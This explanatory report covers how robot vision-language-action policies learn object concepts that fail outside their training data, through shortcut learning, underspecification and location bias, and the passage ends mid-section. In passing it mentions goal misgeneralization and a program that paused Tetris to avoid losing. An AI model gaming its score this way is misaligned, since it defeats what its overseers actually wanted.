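# Leaky abstractions in learned models: how a neural network's grasp of physical objects fails outside its training data

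## Abstractions, learned models and robots that follow instructions

An abstraction is a simplified description of a system that lets someone use it without knowing the details beneath. For example, a person can drag a file into a folder without knowing that the disk contains only bits at various locations. An abstraction is leaky if it fails in some conditions, so that predicting what happens requires knowing those details. Both terms come from software engineering, but they also fit a problem with neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numbers, often billions of them, that a training procedure adjusts to fit example data. A robot controlled by such a network may respond correctly to the word "sponge" a hundred times and then, in an unfamiliar kitchen, wipe the table with the wrong thing. The simplified description "it knows what a sponge is" was useful until the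 robot made that mistake.

### Leaks in ordinary software

The programmer Joel Spolsky popularized the phrase "leaky abstraction" with *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002), an essay on his website Joel on Software. His law is that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky."

Spolsky's main example is TCP, the protocol that carries web pages and email. TCP delivers messages complete and in order, although it runs on top of IP, a more basic protocol that may lose pieces of a message (packets), garble them or deliver them out of sequence. The software at each end checks the packets, resends any that went missing and restores the order, so a programmer can usually assume that messages arrive. But if a pet snake chews through the network cable, in Spolsky's example, resending doesn't help and the message never arrives. If the network is overloaded, the message arrives very slowly.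 Somebody who knows only the simplified description can't make sense of either outcome without learning about packets and cables.

An abstraction can leak and still give correct results. SQL, a language for querying databases, lets a programmer state which records to fetch and leaves the method to the database. Spolsky reports that on some servers a query runs dramatically faster if the programmer adds a condition that already follows from the others, even though the results are identical. To find out why, the programmer has to read the query plan, which lists the steps the database takes, the kind of detail SQL was supposed to hide.

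Four days after the essay appeared, the blog post *Leaky Abstractions* (2002) objected to its wording. It argued that an abstraction is an idea, like a specification, so it can suit a purpose well or badly but cannot fail. A program that does not conform to the specification is wrong, and if a conforming program still gives an unwelcome result, somebody picked the wrong abstraction. This is a fair point about ordinary software, but it assumes that a specification exists.

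Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, turned leakiness into a quantity. Let $x$ be the full state of a system, $a$ a much shorter list of summary numbers, and $Q$ a query, meaning a question about the system. From $a$ alone one can form a guess $m(a)$ about the full state: the probability distribution that agrees with the summary and is otherwise as noncommittal as possible. The leakiness of the abstraction for that query is

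$$\mathcal{L}_Q(x,a) = \mathcal{D}\big[\,Q(p(x)) \,\|\, Q(m(a))\,\big]$$

where $p(x)$ is the real distribution of states and $\mathcal{D}$ measures how far apart two distributions are. A value of zero means that the summary answers the question as well as full knowledge would. A physicist's frictionless plane leaks very little if the question is how fast a puck picks up speed as it slides down a steep slope of smooth ice, and a great deal if the question is whether a crate on a rough, gently sloping board will slide at all. So no abstraction is leaky or sound in general, only for a given set of questions. Millidge scores a whole set by averaging over the queries, each with its own probability. Such an average can sit close to zero while the leak for some rare query is large.

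Alex Irpan, a researcher in robot learning, cites Spolsky's law and adds that the leaks tend to be bigger in robotics, though this is a practitioner's impression that he doesn't support with measurements. He attributes the difference partly to hardware, since most robots are more experimental than a laptop, but more to the physical world. Sensors and motors are imperfect, and anything in the world may change without the program causing it. Irpan was describing the gap between code and reality. A learned model adds another gap, between human words and whatever the network computes from its camera images.

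### Learning from demonstrations

A robot's policy is the learned function that turns sensor readings and any instructions into movements. Many policies come from imitation learning, which *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review of the field, defines as learning a task by observing or emulating an expert's demonstrations. Typically, a person steers the robot through the task by remote control while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands at each moment. Someone labels the recording with a written instruction, such as "put the plate in the sink".

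What follows is statistical fitting. Write $o_t$ for the robot's observation at time $t$, $\ell$ for the instruction, and $a_{t:t+H}$ for the short run of actions that came next in the demonstration. The network, with its adjustable numbers $\theta$, assigns a probability to every possible run of actions. Black, Brown and colleagues, in *π0.5*, a description of a household-robot policy from the company Physical Intelligence, give the usual training objective:

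$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(a_{t:t+H},\,o_t,\,\ell)\sim\mathcal{D}} \, \log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\ell)$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, and the procedure searches for the $\theta$ that maximizes the probability of the demonstrated actions. The formula contains nothing about plates or sinks, so two ways of identifying the plate score the same if they lead to the same movements in every demonstration.

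The training distribution is the range of situations the demonstrations cover, together with how often each occurs. A situation that is absent from it or very rare in it is out of distribution. For π0.5, the most directly relevant data were about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, such as other kinds of robot and the web. To test the policy on new objects, Black and colleagues counted a new item from a familiar category as in distribution and an item from an unseen category as out of distribution. That division is sensible but not the only one possible, since a familiar sponge in an unfamiliar spot, or beside an object that never appeared in the same image during training, may also have no precedent in the data.

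The network turns an image into a long list of numbers, which each layer transforms into another list. A representation is a pattern of internal activity that encodes something in the input. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) treat every representation as a representation of some feature, where features are the variables that matter in the network's computation. A feature might correspond to an edge, to the colour yellow, or to something no language has a word for. Features generally do not match single neurons. Researchers have to posit them and then look for evidence, much as physicists did with subatomic particles.

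### One instruction, step by step

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy built on a model pretrained on images and text. It takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, from the nonprofit Physical AI Safety Institute, describes one popular method. The pretrained model reads and writes text as tokens, which are numbered fragments of words. Engineers reassign the tokens it uses least to stand for movements, then train it further on remote-controlled demonstrations until its output reproduces the demonstrated movements. This approach is attractive because web data include far more pictures and descriptions of household objects than any robot dataset does, and some of what the model learned from them carries over to controlling the robot.

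π0.5 follows a variant of this recipe. Its maker has since released a successor, π0.7, but Black and colleagues describe the earlier model closely enough that one can trace a single command through it. Suppose somebody tells the robot, in a kitchen absent from its training data, to place the dishes in the sink.

The robot has two arms with grippers, a wheeled base and four cameras, one facing forward, one facing back and one on each wrist. Software cuts the images into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It also turns the words of the instruction into lists of numbers, along with the joint positions, which enter as text. One large network takes in all these lists and first outputs a short line of text naming the next subtask, such as "pick up the plate".

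The same network then produces the movement, using a smaller set of weights called the "action expert". This starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a chunk, a brief sequence of targets for the arms, grippers, torso and wheels. Each moment in the chunk takes 18 or 19 numbers, depending on the robot. Simple controllers receive the targets 50 times a second and drive the motors towards them. No separate program plans the path or checks for collisions. The cycle then repeats with new images, though the line of text changes less often than the movements.

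Black and colleagues write the arrangement as a product of two probabilities, with $\hat{\ell}$ for the subtask:

$$\pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H},\hat{\ell}\mid o_t,\ell)=\pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\hat{\ell})\;\pi_\theta(\hat{\ell}\mid o_t,\ell)$$

The last factor covers the choice of subtask, and the one before it covers the choice of movement. The movement factor does not include the person's original instruction $\ell$, so once the network has output "pick up the plate", the arm's motion depends only on that line and the robot's observations. The network therefore has to match the word "plate" to the right object in the scene twice, once when it outputs the line and again when it directs the arm. It does not look up a definition of a plate either time.

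Other VLAs differ internally but have similar interfaces. *ACCRUE* (2026), which presents a method for teaching a policy new tasks one after another, treats the policy as a black box that takes images, joint positions and an instruction and returns a chunk of actions. The method uses only this interface, regardless of how the policy works internally. This is a convenient abstraction in the ordinary software sense.

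### The word and the features beneath it

People who tell a robot to pick up a "sponge" expect it to reach for what they would call a sponge. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) notes that people find it easier to specify tasks at a high level, but a robot then needs more capabilities to carry them out. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) combine the high and low levels in one network, with language at the high level and learned representations of movement at the low level.

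In this abstraction, the upper layer is the word "sponge". The lower layer is the features the network computes to turn pixels into movement, perhaps a yellow block shape or a position beside the tap. As long as those features pick out sponges and nothing else, the user can ignore them, just as a programmer ignores packets.

The comparison with TCP breaks down because engineers specified what TCP should do before writing programs to do it, whereas nobody specified what "sponge" should mean for the robot. Probably nobody could, since engineers use machine learning largely for tasks whose rules they cannot state. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi put it, "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown." This undercuts the 2002 objection to Spolsky, because without a specification one cannot tell whether a failure comes from a faulty program or a badly chosen abstraction. The only remaining standard is the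 human concept of a sponge, which engineers conveyed to the network solely through examples. A policy that fits every demonstration perfectly may therefore still make the robot wipe the table with a block of yellow cheese.

A neural network's lower layer also comes without documentation. A programmer with a slow query can open the query plan, and one with a dead connection can check the cable. Anyone with a network's file can read every weight exactly and repeat any computation, but no manual lists which numbers have to do with sponges. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a paradox that researchers have complete knowledge of the network at the lowest level but cannot readily use that knowledge to predict what it will do. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops a mathematical theory for relating the lower level to the higher one, likens the work to studying the weather or an economy. According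 to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), current robot policies are so opaque that it is extremely difficult to understand why one succeeds or fails, which makes it harder to debug them and choose better training data.

Ordinary software is often poorly specified too, so the contrast with learned models is easy to overstate. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) describes a component that measured wafers in a semiconductor plant. When its developer changed some data that the component collected for internal use, other teams complained because their programs had come to depend on that unpublished data. Shaw observes that the reasons behind a design often survive only as oral history. In Shaw's account, AI differs because it relies on statistical prediction, so any assurance about its results can only be probabilistic. With a learned model, there is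 also nobody to ask about the reasons, because no designer decided which features should represent a sponge.

### Earlier uses of the phrase in machine learning

"Leaky abstraction" is not an established technical term in machine learning, and writers who borrowed it from software have applied it to quite different things. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) applies Spolsky's law to a language model's chat window, an interface that people designed. The window hides an enormous network behind a text box, and the hidden complexity causes unexpected failures that one can debug only by understanding the underlying system.

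The forum post *False assumptions and leaky abstractions in machine learning and AI safety* is about the field's own working assumptions. One of them is that data are "i.i.d.", meaning that every example is drawn independently from the same distribution. Researchers make this true by construction when they randomly split one fixed dataset into training and test sets, but it may not hold for a robot in a stranger's kitchen. The post's use of "leaky abstractions" is therefore close to the one in this report, although the post concerns how researchers state problems rather than what a network has learned.

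Another post, *neural networks as non leaky mathematical abstraction*, takes the opposite view, arguing that a programmer can design a working network after a few days' study without mastering the calculus used in training, whereas older methods require the user to understand the mathematics. A commenter disagreed, having often failed to get new training objectives to work without understanding what went on "under the hood". Even if the post is right, its argument applies only to building networks. Someone who can easily build one may still be unable to predict how it will handle an object such as a sponge.

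Millidge's measure is the most general of these uses and carries over most directly. The abstraction is the human word, the queries are the situations in which someone relies on it, and the leak is the difference between what people expect from the word and what the robot does. The formula can't be applied literally because it would require a probability distribution over kitchens, and no such distribution is available.

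"Information leakage" is different from a leaky abstraction. In research on concept-based models, which make predictions using human-understandable concepts, the term refers to extra information that passes through along with the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that forbidding this leakage outright does harm when the list of concepts is incomplete.

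The natural abstraction hypothesis comes from writing on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. According to the reference entry *Natural Abstraction*, the hypothesis is that the physical world lends itself to certain summaries, and that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn approximately the same ones humans use. If that is right, a network with enough experience of kitchens should learn something close to the human concept of a sponge without anyone specifying it. The abstraction could still leak, because even a slight difference between the network's concept and the human one could lead a robot to pick up the wrong object in some kitchens.

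## What it means for a learned concept of an object to fail

To state exactly how a network's concept can match the human one in training and fail elsewhere, let $h(x)$ be the object a person would mean by the instruction in scene $x$, let $f(x)$ be the object the policy acts on, and let $P$ be the training distribution. The policy's concept fails if

$$\Pr_{x\sim P}\big[f(x)\neq h(x)\big]\le\varepsilon \quad\text{but}\quad f(x')\neq h(x')\ \text{ for some } x' \text{ out of distribution}$$

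where $\varepsilon$ is a small error rate, such as 1%. The first condition excludes policies that are simply bad at telling objects apart. The second requires only one scene, so almost every learned concept probably fails somewhere, and the practical questions are how often people meet such scenes and how much damage the error does. The formula covers only the choice of object. The movement can stay competent, with the arm gripping the wrong thing firmly and wiping in even strokes.

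"Concept" here means only the pattern of choices $f$, regardless of how the network produces it. For a concept of an action, such as wiping, $f$ and $h$ would refer to movements instead of objects.

A finite set of examples does not usually determine such a pattern. Achille and Soatto (2022), in *On Binding Objects to Symbols*, contrast a dataset with the infinite set of all the data through which a concept could appear. Pictures labelled "kitchen" would also fit "indoors", "furniture" or "white stuff", and would single out kitchens only if they covered all the ways kitchens vary, including light, materials and viewpoint. In the paper's idealized setting, a learner can sometimes capture a concept from finite data, but an outside observer cannot in general know, in finite time, that it has.

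### The wiping example

Suppose engineers record 1,000 demonstrations of a robot wiping a table with a sponge. In 990 of them, the sponge is yellow and lies to the left of the sink. In the other ten, it is green and lies to the right, with nothing yellow in view and nothing on the left. A network trained on these demonstrations might learn to pick up the sponge, whatever is yellow, or whatever lies left of the sink. The first rule is right in all 1,000 scenes. The other two are right in only 99% of them, because nothing in the ten green-sponge scenes is yellow or left of the sink.

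Held-out data (demonstrations set aside for testing) come from the same distribution as the training data and give the same scores on average. A test on 100 held-out scenes has a 37% chance of including none of the odd ones, in which case all three rules score perfectly. A test needs about 300 scenes to have a 95% chance of showing even one error from the colour rule. On a real robot, one error in 300 could easily be mistaken for chance.

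Now put the robot in a kitchen with a blue sponge and a yellow packet of cheese.

| Rule for what to pick up | Held-out score | Sponge left of the sink, cheese right | Cheese left of the sink, sponge right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sponge | 100% | sponge | sponge |
| Whatever is yellow | 99% | cheese | cheese |
| Whatever is left of the sink | 99% | sponge | cheese |
| Whatever is yellow, or green if nothing is yellow | 100% | cheese | cheese |

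When the sponge is on the left, the position rule gives the right answer, but only because of where the sponge is. The rule in the bottom row is more troubling. It makes no errors on the training distribution, so testing on held-out data from that distribution can't distinguish it from the identity rule, yet it makes the robot take the cheese in both arrangements. A real network may not follow any of these rules exactly. It may weigh colour, shape and position together, and the robot might then take the cheese only under some lamps or from some angles.

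The example is constructed, and there seems to be no documented case of a robot wiping a table with the wrong item. *LaST0* (2026), which presents a vision-language-action model, reports a robot arm that failed to wipe a whiteboard clean, but the arm held the right eraser, slightly too high. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) reports a closer match: π0.5, the household policy described earlier, twice mistook an eggplant for a grape in a cluttered scene. The paper attributes this to their similar colours. Two errors are too few to establish that the policy identifies objects by colour, though a policy that did so would make this kind of error.

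### Where the leak is

There are two ways to read the cheese incident as a leaky abstraction. In the first, the abstraction is inside the network, which reduces the whole kitchen to a summary in which the yellow thing is the thing to wipe with. The network's concept leaks because this summary omits a detail that matters in the real kitchen it is dealing with.

On the other reading, the abstraction belongs to the people around the robot, who describe it as knowing what a sponge is. In the new kitchen, the network applies the same rule as before, but this description no longer predicts what the robot will do, so the description is a leaky abstraction of the network.

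These readings lead to different repairs. Suppose an engineer discovers the colour rule and starts telling people that the robot "picks up whatever is yellow". They can now predict that it will pick up the cheese, so the description no longer leaks, but the robot still wipes the table with cheese. If the engineer instead retrains the network on sponges of many colours and this works, the robot picks up the sponge, and the old description becomes accurate in that kitchen without being revised. Someone who wants a clean table needs the retraining, but the better description could be enough for someone who only has to decide whether the robot may work unsupervised.

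The second reading is closer to Spolsky's original sense and has a long history in animal psychology. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) relates an anecdote about rats that appeared to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, although rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint on the walls, so they could run the maze, but the experimenters' explanation was wrong.

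To guard against this, Geirhos and colleagues adapt a principle that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1903 for interpreting animal behavior. Nobody should credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut adequately explains its performance. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in training but is not what the task is about. This is sensible advice, but held-out results alone could never show that a robot knows what a sponge is, because some shortcut like the one in the table's bottom row always fits them equally well. Only a test on which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers can show which one the robot learned.

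### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* brought together problems that researchers had studied under names such as "dataset bias" and "the Clever Hans effect". It sorts all possible rules into nested sets. Some rules fit the training data, and some of those also work on held-out data from the same distribution. This smaller set includes the rule people intended, which also works on data from elsewhere, and rules that rely on shortcuts, which fail on that data.

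Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of its picture, and every moon was in one of the other two corners. The moons were also smaller, so a rule based on shape, location or the number of white pixels would fit these data. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When location no longer predicted the shape, its performance fell to random guessing, so it had learned the location rule.

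Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the right criterion. The paper describes the intended rule as "in the eye of the beholder". It also points out that a convolutional network, a common design for images, could not have taken this shortcut because of how it is built. The rule a network learns therefore depends on its architecture as well as its data. The network did generalize, since it applied the location rule consistently to pictures it had never processed, but it did not generalize in the intended direction.

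Training may not favour the identity rule, even though it scores slightly better than the colour rule in the wiping example. Geirhos and colleagues give two reasons. Standard training procedures tend towards simple functions, and the usual objective for classifiers does little to drive further learning once a network has a simple predictor that works. Colour is simple to compute from a few pixels, whereas recognizing a sponge by shape and texture is more complex.

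Tsotsos and Luo (2021), in *Probing the Effect of Selection Bias on Generalization*, add that a network may be unable to recover a feature such as colour if the training images did not vary it enough. Ten green sponges in 1,000 demonstrations provide very little variation in colour. The paper's argument is a thought experiment and was not tested on a trained network. Tsotsos and Luo also concede that we may not know every attribute that defines a domain, so their advice to look for gaps in the data is hard to follow completely.

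*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of shortcut learning to robots. It divides what a robot observes into factors $u$ that should determine its action, such as the instruction and the positions of objects, and factors $v$ that should not, such as the background and camera viewpoint. A policy has learned a shortcut if its actions depend on $v$. This can happen whenever $u$ and $v$ are correlated in the training data. They often are in large robot datasets, because these pool recordings from many laboratories, each with its own cameras and tasks.

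For two laboratories that have no viewpoints and no tasks in common, Xing and colleagues calculate how strongly $u$ and $v$ are linked, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each fully reveals the other):

$$\bar{I}(u,v)=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

$C$ is the total variety within the two laboratories' data, measured in bits. If each laboratory uses a single viewpoint and a single task, $C$ is 0 and the link is 1, so a policy can ignore the instruction and go by the viewpoint alone. If each uses 16 viewpoints and 16 tasks equally often, $C$ is 16 and the link drops to 0.2. Even then, a policy can tell from the viewpoint which laboratory made the recording, and so rule out half the tasks. To remove that clue, the two laboratories' data must also overlap.

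The theory assumes that the two kinds of factor are independent within each laboratory's data. This is only roughly true, but the behaviour it predicts occurs. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues told three policies trained on such a pooled dataset to put the spoon on the towel. All three instead picked up a coke, a task from a different part of the dataset. They also trained a policy called π0 on a real robot, with one instruction always filmed from viewpoint A and another always from viewpoint B. When given the second instruction from viewpoint A, the robot carried out the first. This is better evidence than the simulation because the experimenters created the correlation between instruction and viewpoint themselves and then broke it.

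### Underspecification

Two networks trained in the same way on the same data often fail in different ways, so shortcuts in the data can't be the whole explanation. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed this and distinguished two kinds of failure.

In a structural failure, the rule that scores best in training is the wrong one. One example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks carry real information about the diagnosis, so the best-scoring network has to use them, but a patient whom no doctor has examined won't have any. In underspecification, by contrast, many learned functions fit the training data equally well, and accidents of the training procedure determine which one the network learns.

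A simple model of an epidemic shows how this works. Early on, the number of infected people grows at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is how fast the disease spreads and $D$ is how many days a person stays infectious. We can estimate only this difference from early case counts. Both $\beta=0.4$ with $D=5$ and $\beta=0.3$ with $D=10$ give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, so they fit the early data equally well, and collecting more of it would not help us choose between them. But the first pair implies that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 30%.

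To look for the same effect in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The copies were almost equally accurate on held-out photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the original photographs did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

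Pixelation is artificial, and the effect was smaller on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar kinds of objects in unusual settings. The spread in accuracy there was about twice the normal one. Pairs of copies gave different answers on 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ImageNet photographs from the same categories. Part of that rise must come from lower accuracy, since two copies that are both wrong can give different wrong answers. Still, on about half the images, someone who had studied one copy could not have relied on it to predict another's answer.

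The wiping example is underspecified because the identity rule and the rule in the table's bottom row both score 100%. If engineers trained two robots on the same 1,000 demonstrations with different random seeds, one could take the blue sponge and the other the cheese, even though their held-out scores were the same. D'Amour and colleagues studied image, language and medical models, so applying their findings to robots is an inference, but vision-language-action models are also large networks whose training data omit many combinations of objects and places.

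### Failures that look similar

A robot that drops the sponge fails to wipe the table, but its concept of a sponge may be fine. *Spa-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for real robots, sorts failures into nine kinds and counts a grasp failure only if the robot first selected the intended object. Another category covers robots that pick the right kind of object but the wrong one of several. In that case the concept of a mug, for example, may be sound, and the error lies in how the policy handled a phrase such as "the mug behind the bowl".

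A policy can fail by choosing the wrong object or by failing to lift the right one, and its success rate alone doesn't distinguish the two. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) describes a policy that picked up a pair of eyeglasses in five of 16 attempts. In six of the failures, the robot went to a different object first, and in the other five it grabbed the glasses but didn't lift them. The paper's method, which edits the network's weights directly, helped only when the policy had the wrong target. This suggests that the two failures have separate causes, even in the same task.

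A mistake caused by missing information is different from a failure of the concept. If a baker makes a cake that looks exactly like a sponge, a camera image cannot show which it is, and a person who saw only that image would make the same mistake. That person would still identify the packet of cheese correctly. *The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robots that copy tasks from videos, excludes look-alikes such as a wax banana for the related reason that their form does not match their purpose. Missing information is a weaker excuse for a robot that can touch things, because it could squeeze the cake, as an unsure person would. Achille and Soatto argue that control over what one's sensors record is essential for learning physical concepts.

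An adversarial input has been altered, often too slightly for people to notice, to change a network's answer. The resulting error fits the definition of a failed concept, and Geirhos and colleagues think such inputs arise at least partly from shortcut learning. But an attacker has to search for a change that defeats the network, whereas other failures occur on ordinary inputs, such as a photo of cheese in a kitchen, that nobody designed to fool it.

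A failed object concept is hardest to distinguish from goal misgeneralization, an AI safety term for when a system stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one, because both goals led to the same behaviour in training. Such a robot might identify every sponge correctly but sweep the crumbs behind the toaster, where the camera can't see them. A mistaken link between a word and an object is enough to explain the robot with the cheese. But one could also say that robot has the goal of wiping with yellow things, and its behaviour wouldn't show which description is better. Reward hacking is easier to distinguish. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing, which exploited a loophole in the score that was already available during training.

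### The old T-shirt

A robot trained to wipe tables only with cloths might use an old T-shirt when it has no cloth. A person might do the same, and the robot's owner would probably be pleased. But a rule that accepts only cloths would count this as an error, so the definition needs a better account of $h(x)$, the object a person would mean.

Existing benchmarks treat substitution in conflicting ways. *HelpMeOut* (2026), on detecting errors in household tasks, lists using a fork where a spoon is required as a mistake. Zhou and colleagues begin with a person stirring soup with chopsticks instead of a spoon, which they regard as the flexibility robots lack. These views are easier to reconcile if we consider what else is available. Using a fork is odd if a spoon is within reach, but otherwise it is resourceful. Similarly, a robot makes a poor choice if it pulls a T-shirt from the laundry while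 a clean cloth hangs by the sink.

In *The Imitator Game*, a robot watches a video of a person doing a task and then attempts it in the same scene or a changed one. The changed scenes move the objects, replace them with others of the same kind, or replace them with something of a different kind that can serve the same purpose, such as a stone for a hammer. Zhou and colleagues tested four policies on real robots after giving them ten demonstrations of each new task. Human judges rated 42% of attempts successful both in unchanged scenes and when the objects had moved, 39% with replacements of the same kind and 29% with replacements of a different kind.

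The paper concludes that the last step is the decisive barrier. But most of the drop comes from one policy, XSkill, which fell from 56% to 29%, while the other three together fell only from 33% to 29%. The dataset includes wiping a table after a meal, but the scored tasks do not. The evaluation omits the hardest level for some tasks, either because a substitute would be dangerous, as in pouring medication, or because nobody could say what would count as one.

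*Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues, 2026) defines a good substitute tool as one that has the features that cause success in the task at hand. To find those features, the paper's system prompts a vision-language model for properties of a tool that might matter, generates versions of the tool that differ in one property at a time, and runs the task with each version in a simulator. A hockey stick's angled head matters for pulling a distant object closer but is irrelevant for holding down paper.

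By this criterion, a T-shirt is a good substitute because it is soft and absorbs water. The cheese is a bad one, and its yellowness is irrelevant because changing a sponge's colour doesn't affect how clean the table gets. This is a better standard than the object's name, but it still depends on what counts as success, which Akbulut and colleagues take from a description of the task. The T-shirt may wipe perfectly but be somebody's favourite. A sponge last used on the toilet is still a sponge and absorbs well, but almost nobody wants it on the kitchen table. The identity rule, despite its perfect score, would make the robot choose that sponge.

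So $h(x)$ has to mean the object that the user would accept in this scene, given everything the user cares about, and an instruction conveys only part of that. Two people can judge the same wipe differently, so a policy can fail for one and not for the other, much as leakiness by Millidge's measure depends on the questions someone asks. A standard based on purpose also makes it easy to excuse almost any odd choice by saying that the table did get clean. To prevent this, evaluators can decide before the test which objects are acceptable in each scene. They can leave out scenes on which people disagree, but cheese would still count as a failure because nobody would accept it.

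An acceptable choice doesn't prove that the robot has a good rule. If there is no cloth and a yellow T-shirt hangs over a chair, a robot that chooses by colour will take the shirt and seem to have picked a sensible substitute. A second trial with a white T-shirt and a yellow packet of cheese would show whether it was choosing by colour.

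## Acting on the wrong object

Several groups of researchers have changed one thing about a scene and recorded where the robot reaches. Often the arm moves smoothly but goes to the wrong thing. Depending on the experiment, the robot seems to identify the object by its usual location, its colour or shape, or the mere fact that something is within reach, or to mistake a reflection for the object.

### The usual place

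Researchers test many policies on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks, and the best succeed in over 95% of attempts. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from imperceptible shifts in the objects' starting positions. They altered one task, "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", in three ways. When they removed the dressing, the robot reached for where it usually stood and grasped at air. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the robot picked up the soup. When they replaced the instruction with strings such as "xxx", the robot made nearly the same movement as before and fetched the dressing.

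When the network grasped at empty space, it can't have mistaken a similar object for the dressing, because nothing was there. But this doesn't show that it relied on location alone. The rest of the scene was unchanged, so the network may have been repeating the movement that went with the whole scene. Zhou and colleagues present all three results as qualitative examples, so we know that the behaviour occurs but not how often.

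"xxx" has no right response, so fetching the dressing is hardly a mistake, but it suggests that the policy didn't need the words. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, measured this by leaving out the instruction. On LIBERO, a policy called OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 69.1% of attempts without the instruction, compared with 97.1% with it. π0.5's success rate fell from 96.9% to 51.7%, and that of its predecessor, π0, from 94.2% to 18.5%.

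In most LIBERO scenes, a policy can identify the task from the image alone. But the ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal share one scene, so a policy needs the instruction to tell them apart. Without it, none of the three policies scored above 10.2% on these tasks, about what a policy would score by doing the same task every time. With it, all three scored over 95%. The policies can therefore use an instruction, at least where they needed it in training.

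Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of location more directly by moving the target and running 50 attempts per task. The success rates of OpenVLA (an earlier version of OpenVLA-OFT) and π0 dropped to zero once the object was more than 0.2 simulator distance units from its usual place. π0.5 still succeeded sometimes at distances up to about 0.4 units. They report that the arm headed for the object's usual position, which can't be inferred from the success rate alone.

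A year later, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), from the same group, described the same kinds of failure but acknowledged that they "do not by themselves establish memorization" as the cause. Its test results were also better. With the target moved in two LIBERO-Goal tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 73.3% of attempts, although π0 succeeded in only 3.3%.

The test that best separates an object's location from its identity comes from *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which introduced a simulated benchmark called BeTTER. In one task, the robot had to pick either a red object or a blue one. In training, the red object was the lower one, so the word "red" went with a downward movement. The experimenters then put the red object on top. They had trained the policies on all the objects and positions involved, so an unfamiliar movement can't explain the policies'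 errors.

A policy that guessed would pick the correct object half the time. GR00T-N1.6, a policy from the chip company Nvidia, was right in 5% of attempts when the instruction said "red" and 5% when it said "blue". Such consistent errors rule out both guessing and ignoring the instruction. The colour words did affect the policy's movement, but they selected a direction instead of a colour. Another policy, Being-H0.5, mostly went for the upper object whatever the instruction. It was right in 95% of attempts for "red", which was now on top, and 45% for "blue". A third policy, π0.5, was right in 70% and 35% of attempts, respectively. At least two of the three policies therefore chose objects by location instead of identity, though in different ways.

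The same paper reports similar behaviour on a small physical robot arm, after training on 100 demonstrations of putting fruit in a basket. When the experimenters moved a fruit to a new spot, π0.5 still grasped at a position from training. In another trial, the instruction was to put all the fruits in the basket, but the mangosteen was missing. The robot packed the lemon, then grasped at the empty spot where the mangosteen usually lay. This is a fairer test than removing the only target, because the robot can still follow the instruction by packing the lemon and stopping.

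### The familiar object

A familiar object can attract the arm more strongly than an empty spot can. Fang and colleagues showed this with target replacement, a test that keeps the scene fixed and changes only which visible object the instruction names. (A study from October 2026 uses the same method.) Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, has 50 tasks. The table shows how often the gripper touched the requested object and the object from the original training task. Some attempts count in both columns.

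| Policy | Touched the requested object | Touched the training object |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% |

To test whether the policies could find the requested object, Fang and colleagues removed the training object from the scene in 15 of the tasks and gave the same instructions. Contact with the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4% on average, and the rate of completed tasks rose from 20% to 40%. So the policies could often find and handle the requested object once the familiar one was gone. Removing the familiar object should have made no difference if its location alone had attracted the arm. However, more than a third of attempts still never touched the requested object, so attraction to the familiar one isn't the whole explanation.

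Fang and colleagues also tried to strengthen the influence of the words without collecting new demonstrations. Their method computes each movement twice, with the instruction ($a_{\text{cond}}$) and without it ($a_{\text{uncond}}$), then combines the two:

$$a = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}})$$

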